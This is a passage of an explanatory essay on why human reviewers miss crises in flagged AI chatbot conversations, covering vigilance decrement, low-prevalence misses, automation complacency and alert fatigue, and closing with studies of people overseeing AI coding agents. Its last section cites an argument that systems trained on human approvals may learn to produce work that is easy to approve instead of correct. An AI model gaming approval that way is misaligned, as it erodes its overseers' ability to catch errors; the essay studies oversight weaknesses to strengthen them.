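An observer may also miss a target during an attentional lapse, when they don't process the item at all, perhaps because of a distraction or a daydream. The measures d′ and c can't represent such lapses because they assume that the observer weighs the evidence every time.

To measure lapses, researchers vary how strongly each item resembles a target and plot the share of "yes" responses at each strength, which produces an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger resemblance, and poorer discriminability makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't paying attention misses even obvious targets.

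McCarley and Yamani (2021) applied this method to 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. From the first block of the task to the last, the criterion became stricter, discriminability fell and lapses became more frequent.

Later studies confirmed the changes in criterion and lapses, but most did not confirm the loss of discriminability. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalyzed data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly out of line. An earlier analysis, using a conventional measure, had found a highly significant loss of discriminability. When they used psychometric curves, they found an increase in lapses instead. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani found a loss because their observers had to remember a standard, and their memory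 of it, rather than their perception, became less accurate.

In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), including McCarley and Yamani, found that changes in criterion and lapses accounted for most of the decrement. The strongest test so far is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, against moving visual noise. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of discriminability, but found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss, and traced the apparent loss to an error in setting up the statistical model.

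Klein and Feltmate still think a loss of discriminability can't be ruled out for some tasks. They recommend repeating the older comparisons of task types with methods that avoid the illusion. Their caution seems right for tasks that place demands on memory, but given the newer evidence, a stricter criterion and more lapses are more likely causes of a decrement.

### Why the cause matters for choosing a remedy

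The next table applies an illustrative decline of each kind to the reviewer from the worked example, who begins with a neutral criterion. As before, plain crises have a d′ of 3 and veiled ones a d′ of 1. In the second row, the reviewer's criterion rises by half a standard deviation. In the third row, the reviewer lapses on 7% of conversations and reports none of them. In the last row, noisier judgment reduces d′ by 20%.

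| Reviewer's condition | Plain crises caught | Veiled crises caught | Harmless conversations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 98% | 50% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 93% | 31% | 7% |
| More lapses | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Poorer discriminability | 95% | 50% | 21% |

A manager who checked only plain crises would see a small drop in detection in all three cases and couldn't tell which problem the reviewer had. The manager would also need to check veiled crises and false alarms, which differ between the cases.

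If reviewers have become too strict, a company could tell them how common crises are in the queue and how much a miss matters. A second reader who is just as strict would miss many of the same veiled crises. A second reader should help much more with lapses. If two people each lapse independently on 7% of conversations, both will lapse on only about 0.5%. Breaks might also reduce lapses. If discriminability falls because people's memory of the standard fades, a company could display the criteria and some examples beside each conversation.

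### Monitoring for meaning

Most of these experiments used lights, tones or simple shapes. Experiments on cognitive vigilance, in which people judge what symbols mean, have produced much less consistent results.

In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the target was a pair that differed by no more than one, but gradually improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. A later group failed to reproduce the improvement with a complex task, and several studies found little change over time. By contrast, Claypoole and colleagues (2019) reported that the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

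Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024), in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Anyone who looks properly at two digits can tell whether they differ by one, so mistakes are probably blunders or guesses. Signal detection theory assumes that the evidence is uncertain, so a calculated loss of d′ in such a task may be spurious. Some supposedly cognitive tasks also used stimuli that were hard to see. In one, the decline was greatest when distracting letters surrounded the relevant ones, and in another the experimenters obscured the digits with visual noise.

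Gyles and colleagues designed a task without these problems. They asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for malicious activity and showed them four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, both with a standard deviation of 20. The digits were easy to read, but the two ranges overlapped, so people couldn't be certain which kind of activity had produced them. Someone who used only one of the four numbers could reach a d′ of at most 1, while someone who averaged all four could reach 2. Malicious activity occurred on 20% of trials.

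The 180 people whose data the researchers analyzed showed no clear decline in performance over 12 minutes. The hit rate stayed near 76% and the false alarm rate near 30%. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse, but their estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, perhaps through practice. Each change shifted the hit rate by only about one percentage point, and the changes partly offset each other. People still rated the mental effort at 80 out of 100, so a task can feel exhausting even when performance doesn't visibly fall.

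The criterion did not become stricter either, unlike in most sensory tasks. Gyles and colleagues think this is because people knew that 500 was the dividing line and could remember it. Reviewers have no such number. They may have written rules, but phrases like "serious safety concern" are open to interpretation, so their standard could still shift.

### How far the results apply to reviewers

Nobody in these experiments read conversations, and some of the differences should make a reviewer's job easier. The double jump on Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment, while a sentence stays on the screen. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the studies then available that detection doesn't decline when targets remain in view. Reviewers who set their own pace can also pause when their attention drifts, or reread a passage.

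Reviewers who set their own pace still have to notice when their attention has drifted. They can scroll past a sentence without taking it in, and a crisis signal may be one line in a very long conversation. Company speed targets could also reduce their control over the pace. A clinician supervising several live conversations has little such control, which makes their position more like that of Mackworth's observers.

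Reviewers also respond differently from participants in most vigilance experiments, who press a key only for a target. A participant who is daydreaming misses the target by doing nothing, whereas a reviewer must usually make a decision to close each item in a queue. Having to decide might bring the reviewer's attention back to the task, or the reviewer might dismiss items out of habit. The experiments described here do not show which is more common.

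Tests in more realistic settings have had mixed results. According to See, a decrement still appeared when Head and Helton (2012) replaced simple shapes with varied forest and city scenes. But Pigeau and colleagues (1995), who inserted simulated aircraft among the real ones on the screens of North American air defense operators, found no overall decline in detection with time on task, only a decline on the midnight to 7 a.m. shift. In See's view, this is consistent with the laboratory findings, but operators on the other shifts showed no reliable decrement at their own job.

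How much detection falls may depend heavily on how common targets are. Gyles and colleagues note that targets made up 20% of their trials, while in Claypoole's experiment, where detection fell by 35 points, they made up 2% or less. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the worked example, targets make up 8.3% of the review queue, which is between the rates in the two experiments.

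## Laboratory evidence that rare targets are missed from the start

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started work. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more targets the longer they watch.

Researchers usually study the effect of low prevalence with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. The display stays on the screen until they answer yes or no, and they must answer every time, much as a reviewer must decide about each item in a queue. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) note in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* that people still miss targets more often when targets are rare.

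### Wolfe's baggage searches

The best-known experiment is in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Volunteers searched displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In the worked example, crises make up 8.3% of the review queue, which is close to Wolfe's middle condition. They make up only 0.1% of unfiltered conversations, far less than in his rarest condition. The exact percentages would not carry over from pictures to conversations, but if the pattern does, reviewers will miss a smaller share of the crises they read when a filter has selected the conversations.

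Wolfe's group later had volunteers look for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes the comparison as something like 20 threats in 40 bags against 20 in 1,000. The volunteers missed considerably more of the same threats in the larger set.

Someone who searches 1,000 bags works much longer than someone who searches 40, so part of the difference could be a vigilance decrement. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) avoids this problem. People looked for two kinds of target in the same session, one defined by color and the other by orientation. The researchers varied which kind was more common but kept the total number of targets constant. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer, although tiredness should have affected both.

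The two effects can also add up. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond to any that stayed up for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection fell over time whether targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and sensitivity (d′) was higher when targets were more common. A reviewer looking for rare crises could therefore start a shift less able to detect them and become even less able as the shift goes on.

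### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare targets partly because they adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. This was the main change in the experiment with guns and knives. The formula for β also gives a stricter criterion as targets become rarer, and Evans and her coauthors think this habit is useful in most of life, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

People also answer "no" more quickly after a long run of displays without a target, sometimes before they have looked at everything. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that both changes contribute to the prevalence effect. Quitting early can explain why people miss obvious targets, since they may never have looked at them. A reviewer might likewise stop reading a long conversation before the message that matters.

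Early quitting can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

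A third possibility is that people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their last answer. The researchers told everyone how common targets would be and warned them not to answer "no" automatically.

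| Prevalence | Misses, Wolfe's experiment | Misses, no correction key | Misses, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

The group with the correction key initially missed 27% of the rarest targets. They then corrected well over half of those misses, usually without seeing the display again. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves.

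That conclusion is too strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches, the effect persisted even when people could correct their mistakes. It also persisted when the response keys switched from trial to trial so that no key press could become a habit.

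But the experiment did expose a weakness in the usual measurements, d′ and c, which can make slips look like a change in criterion. For the group without a correction key, the formulas give a d′ of 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37, as it would if only the criterion had changed. The other group's corrections suggest that many of these misses were slips by people who had recognized the tool. A manager who saw only a reviewer's decisions could likewise blame excessive caution for errors caused by haste.

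### Radiologists and airport officers

Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore did not expect radiologists to miss rare diseases because of hasty key presses. They cited a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Reviewers who spend three minutes on a conversation should be even less prone to hasty key presses.

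Gur's measure of accuracy, however, doesn't depend on the criterion, so it can stay the same while readers become stricter and miss more disease. Gur's group reanalyzed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as would be expected if their criterion had shifted.

Evans and colleagues tested radiologists in their normal work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening at a large hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after the insertions ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

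| | Routine screening, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were not too faint to see. The rates in the table give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists needed stronger evidence in the clinic before they flagged a case. The same rates give a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

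The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, but a strong motivation to avoid needless recalls would also lead to more misses. They could not separate the effects of prevalence and motivation, because radiologists would immediately notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

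Training and experience don't eliminate the prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues found it among specialists who screen for cervical cancer. Wolfe's group found in 2013 that newly trained airport officers missed more threats when threats were rare, though the officers received feedback only when threats were common, which may have caused some of the difference.

### Rare kinds of target

A queue can contain many crises overall but very few of a particular kind. Evidence from the smartphone game Airport Scanner suggests that the rarest kinds are especially easy to miss. Stephen Mitroff and a colleague analyzed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the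 30 types that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had chosen to play a game and had less practice with the rarest items, so the gap may overstate the effect of rarity for trained staff.

Targets defined only by category are also easy to miss, especially when they are rare. In *How did I miss that?* (2017), people searched for specific objects they had memorized and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%. A reviewer who mostly sees plain statements about suicide may similarly miss an unusual sign of planned violence, because "a sign that someone is in danger" is a category with no fixed list of members.

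Rare kinds of crisis may also be harder for the filter to catch. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, warn that people who label training data also miss rare cases, and that AI systems can learn to make the same mistakes.

### When rarity makes people see more threats

In other experiments, people have reported more threats as threats became rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. For some students, this share later fell to a small minority, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

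The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become less common, and when they paid people to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

The same thing happened with judgments of danger. Forty-eight students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, students began to see threats in faces they would have considered harmless before.

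Levari and colleagues also used written material. They asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals, which averaged about 25 words. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. These students became more likely to reject borderline proposals, while the other students did not change.

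A reviewer whose standard shifted in this way would catch more veiled crises but also report more users who were not in crisis. If real crises became much less common, the number of reports might hardly fall, and a manager could wrongly conclude that users were in as much danger as before.

### What determines the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback could reverse the effect. They repeated the blue and purple dot task online and analyzed data from 51 people. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People then became more lenient about calling a dot blue when they received no feedback, but stricter when they learned after each answer whether they were right. Their ability to tell the colors apart (d′) stayed largely the same in both cases.

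The researchers suggest that feedback changes which information people respond to. Without feedback, people notice that they are saying "yes" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by saying it more readily. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, because there are more opportunities to make them, and become stricter.

Feedback also mattered in a search task. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the psychologist Patrick Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts at the lower prevalence. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss more at the lower prevalence, but they did raise more false alarms.

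But people can become stricter without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and participants who couldn't correct themselves still missed three times as many targets at 2% prevalence as at 50%. They knew how rare targets were from a notice shown before each set of displays. Feedback may matter partly because it gives people the same information, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) proposes. The radiologists in Evans's study also knew from their work that few of their patients had cancer.

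The effect of rarity also depends on the kind of judgment. Someone looking for a hammer in a cluttered picture rarely mistakes anything else for one, so their definition of a hammer has little room to expand. The main danger is that they stop looking too soon. Someone judging a face in plain view can't overlook it in the same way, but can change their mind about what counts as threatening. Both effects can therefore occur in the same job. A reviewer might skim past a plain statement of intent in a long transcript, then report a borderline remark in the next one.

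Levari's ethics task is the closest of these experiments to reviewing short flagged passages. The students read text at their own pace and judged its meaning against a standard with no exact definition. Reviewing whole transcripts is more like visual search, because the reviewer must first find the relevant passage.

Even the ethics task differs from a reviewer's job, because the share of unethical proposals fell during a single session, whereas crises may be about equally rare in a queue for months. Reviewers also don't fit neatly into either of Lyu's groups. They will probably become stricter if they hear mostly about needless alerts, but they might become more lenient if they hear nothing and don't know how common crises are in the queue.

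### Experiments with phishing emails

An experiment with phishing emails tested more directly whether rarity affects reading. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people do simulated office work involving 300 emails. Phishing attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and those at 1% were significantly more likely to succeed. The security company Kaspersky points out that only 33 students took part. At 1%, each would have seen only three attacks, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

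Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at spotting the remaining attacks as an automatic filter blocks more of them. A crisis filter has the opposite effect because it sends suspicious items to reviewers instead of removing them. The paradox could still affect a clinician who supervises a chatbot live. If the chatbot gets better at preventing dangerous exchanges, the clinician will see fewer of them and may be less ready for the next one.

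Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that when phishing was rare, people could be worse at telling it from legitimate email, not just less willing to label an email as phishing. However, people performed close to chance in all three experiments, and were overconfident. Most of their difficulty evidently came from the emails themselves.

In a later master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to confirm the effect using real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group, but the groups did not differ significantly in misses, criterion or discriminability. The evidence for a prevalence effect in reading is therefore much weaker than the evidence from images, and none of these email experiments asked people to recognize distress.

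## How people check less when a machine has checked first

A filter makes crises more common in the reviewer's queue, which should help the reviewer recognize them. But the reviewer may also read less carefully because a machine has already examined the conversation. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for people's tendency to check a machine less when it is usually right. A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice, or treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence.

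### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a factory or an aircraft can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

A crisis filter divides the work in a similar way. In the worked example, it clears 989,110 of the million conversations and leaves reviewers the 10,890 that look suspicious. Reviewers no longer see the easy cases or the ordinary conversations that might have taught them how people usually talk about death or anger.

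Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators don't closely watch a machine that has run well for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A reviewer can likewise fill in a decision form without taking in the conversation.

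It is also odd to ask a person to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether the machine's decisions seemed acceptable, not whether it was following its rules correctly. Reviewers of AI conversations have an advantage because they can read the user's words themselves. But if a filter's risk score draws on weeks of earlier messages, a reviewer who sees only today's conversation can't easily tell whether a surprising score is a mistake.

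Taking over from a machine requires skill and knowledge that operators find harder to recall when they seldom use them. They acquire that knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Reviewers often practice judging flagged conversations, but they rarely learn what happened to the user. They also never practice finding a crisis in unflagged text, which they would need to do in an audit or if the filter broke down.

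An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation between a stranger and a chatbot has had no such preparation.

Reviewers face serious cases far more often than pilots do. A pilot may go years without a serious automation failure, while the reviewer in the worked example judges 20 conversations an hour and sees a real crisis about every 36 minutes. Bainbridge recognized that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain experience through their normal work, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most training. Loss of skill should therefore be a smaller problem for most reviewers than for pilots, except with unusual kinds of crisis. A clinician who supervises a chatbot that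 almost always behaves well is much more like the pilot.

A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge supported her argument with research on related problems and examples from industry. Direct experimental evidence of complacency came ten years after her paper.

### Experiments on complacency

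Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

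After about 20 minutes, people whose automation behaved consistently detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. Complacency in this experiment therefore required both consistent automation and other work to do.

A reviewer with a single conversation on the screen is more like the people who had only one task, while a clinician following several live conversations, or a moderator who must also check for fraud and threats, is more like those who had three. The filter will also seem constant to all of these reviewers, because they cannot see its hit rate change.

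Later experiments used automation that rarely failed. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came near the end than near the beginning. In *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored the automation less well as it became more reliable. These results don't isolate the effect of trusting a machine, because the experiments on prevalence showed that rare failures are hard to detect even without automation.

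Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared people doing a task with and without an automatic aid. In the experiment, reported in *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their simulated aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

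| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |

The six unannounced events were the same for both groups, so their rarity can't explain the difference. The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which doesn't match the 59% implied by the average. The aid still improved performance overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. A company that measured only overall performance would see a gain and might not notice that people were missing about two in five of the events the aid failed to announce.

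The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors, because the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

### A second person and a warning

In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs did no better than students working alone. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one acting as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

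People may put in less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment Skitka cites, people trying to detect brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But the co-pilots were also busy and looked at the same screen as the pilots. Two reviewers who read a conversation separately, without seeing each other's decisions, would be less likely to leave the work to each other.

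The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, a second that they must, and a third learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group. Telling people that they must check made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. None of these measures reduced the number of events people missed when the aid was silent.

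### An explanation based on attention

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone with several tasks will give less attention to the one a machine appears to be handling. This saves effort and usually does no harm, so the person has little reason to stop. When the machine fails, the person may not look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

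This explains why people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It also suggests that experience won't solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Their conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is slightly too strong, because Skitka's participants followed fewer wrong instructions when they had learned about the bias. But they still followed more than two out of six.

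Reviewers can focus too narrowly even within one conversation. If the filter highlights a suspicious message, they may read that message carefully and skim the rest. They will then judge the highlighted message well but could miss a more serious statement 50 messages later.

### Trusting the filter's silence and trusting its flags

Researchers distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when a machine raises an alert, from reliance, the tendency not to act when it raises none. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use these definitions in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* to test whether the two responses are independent. In crisis review, compliance and reliance can lead to quite different mistakes.

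Relying too much on the filter means assuming that whatever it didn't flag is safe. Reviewers who work through a queue of flagged conversations can't make this mistake about whole conversations, because they never see the unflagged ones. They can make it about parts of a conversation that the filter didn't highlight, or when a conversation flagged for possible fraud also contains a suicide plan. A live supervisor who waits for alerts can make it at any time.

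Supervisors are strongly tempted to ignore unflagged conversations because the machine is nearly always right not to flag them. In the worked example, only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations contain a crisis, or about one in 9,900. A supervisor who ignored them all would probably never find out about the crises they missed.

Too much compliance means accepting a flag without enough evidence of a crisis. Skitka's participants made a similar error when they followed instructions that their gauges contradicted. In a queue where 11 of every 12 flags are false, reviewers will soon learn that a flag alone is weak evidence. A more specific label could still sway them. If the filter labels one conversation "imminent danger" and another "low risk", reviewers may interpret the same ambiguous sentence differently in each.

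Reviewers can also comply too little, dismissing real crises along with the false alarms.

### When people stop believing alerts

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore alerts, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured it in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Participants working on another task heard alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be genuine, so they responded to far fewer when most were false.

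Reviewers who did this in the worked example would report about 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations. If they chose at random, they would catch only about 75 of the 900 crises. If they read the conversations, with a d′ of 2 and a criterion strict enough to produce 900 reports, they would catch about 530, compared with 757 at a neutral criterion. The cry-wolf effect could make reviewers miss more than 200 additional crises, even if they read every conversation properly.

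Ignoring alerts can have benefits too. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots flew a simulated course while a cockpit display warned them of other aircraft. As more of the warnings became false, the pilots complied with them less often but flew better. They had apparently shifted some of their attention from the unreliable warnings to flying.

Experimenters disagree about whether false alarms also change what people do when the machine is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. After many false alarms, people may come to distrust the machine in general. In other experiments, misses also made people less willing to act on the machine's alerts, so compliance and reliance may not be as separate as their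 definitions suggest.

A larger dispute is whether the cry-wolf effect occurs in skilled work at all. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records surrounding 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false warnings did not ignore true warnings or respond late to them more often, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often begun to respond before the warning appeared.

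Controllers could do this because they were already watching the aircraft. A participant in an alarm experiment often has little information besides the alarm, so the alarm's past accuracy matters more. The comparison between facilities is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since facilities with many false warnings may differ in other ways, such as traffic or staffing. But it does show that a high rate of false alerts doesn't always lead professionals to ignore them.

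Like the controllers, reviewers can inspect the evidence behind an alert, but they have seen nothing beforehand and seldom learn whether their decision was right. The share of false alerts in their queue is also much higher than 47%. The people who receive a company's final warning may be more vulnerable to the effect than reviewers are. A friend notified through OpenAI's Trusted Contact gets a short message without the transcript. After two or three false alarms, that friend can judge the next message by little more than whether the earlier ones were right.

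### How people oversee current AI systems

Recent research on AI oversight is mostly about programmers, who increasingly ask an AI agent to write code and then decide whether to accept it. Experiments in this setting are useful because researchers can plant an error and see whether anyone catches it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic test detected, and in two it had an error that the test missed. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

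Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they had checked the work properly would have given little warning of the errors they missed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required test, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the error. In one task, a program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a canceled charge did not reveal the error. Participants had to test a refund or read the relevant code to find it.

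In 35 cases, participants produced results that could have exposed the error, but in five of these they did not recognize the error. A reviewer could fail in similar ways. Searching a transcript for the word "suicide" as an additional check won't reveal a plan to attack a school, and a reviewer who finds the important sentence may still take it for a joke.

Seeing the AI fail may have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. They also found no overall difference between hidden errors that came before a visible failure and those that came after one.

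Everyone in the experiment had to use the AI, and no group reviewed the same code without being told it had passed a test. The experiment therefore shows that people often missed errors in AI-written work, but not how many they would have missed in a colleague's work. Skitka's older experiment is better evidence that automation itself reduces checking.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said that they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or the AI had done well before. Others realized only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". These accounts suggest why people check less, but they depend on memory, and people could not report lapses they never discovered.

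In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than a person can examine them. The person gets one approval request after another and begins to approve them out of habit. The person also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to recognize a mistake. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce work that people approve easily instead of work that is correct.

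This last step could happen in crisis review if a company retrains its filter on reviewers' decisions. Each real crisis that a reviewer dismisses would enter the training data as a harmless conversation, and the filter may become less likely to flag similar ones. Reviewers would then see fewer of them and have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

This position paper reports no experiment. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. This reply is reasonable for someone supervising an agent through many steps, but less convincing for crisis reviewers, whose main job is still to read and evaluate text that somebody else wrote.

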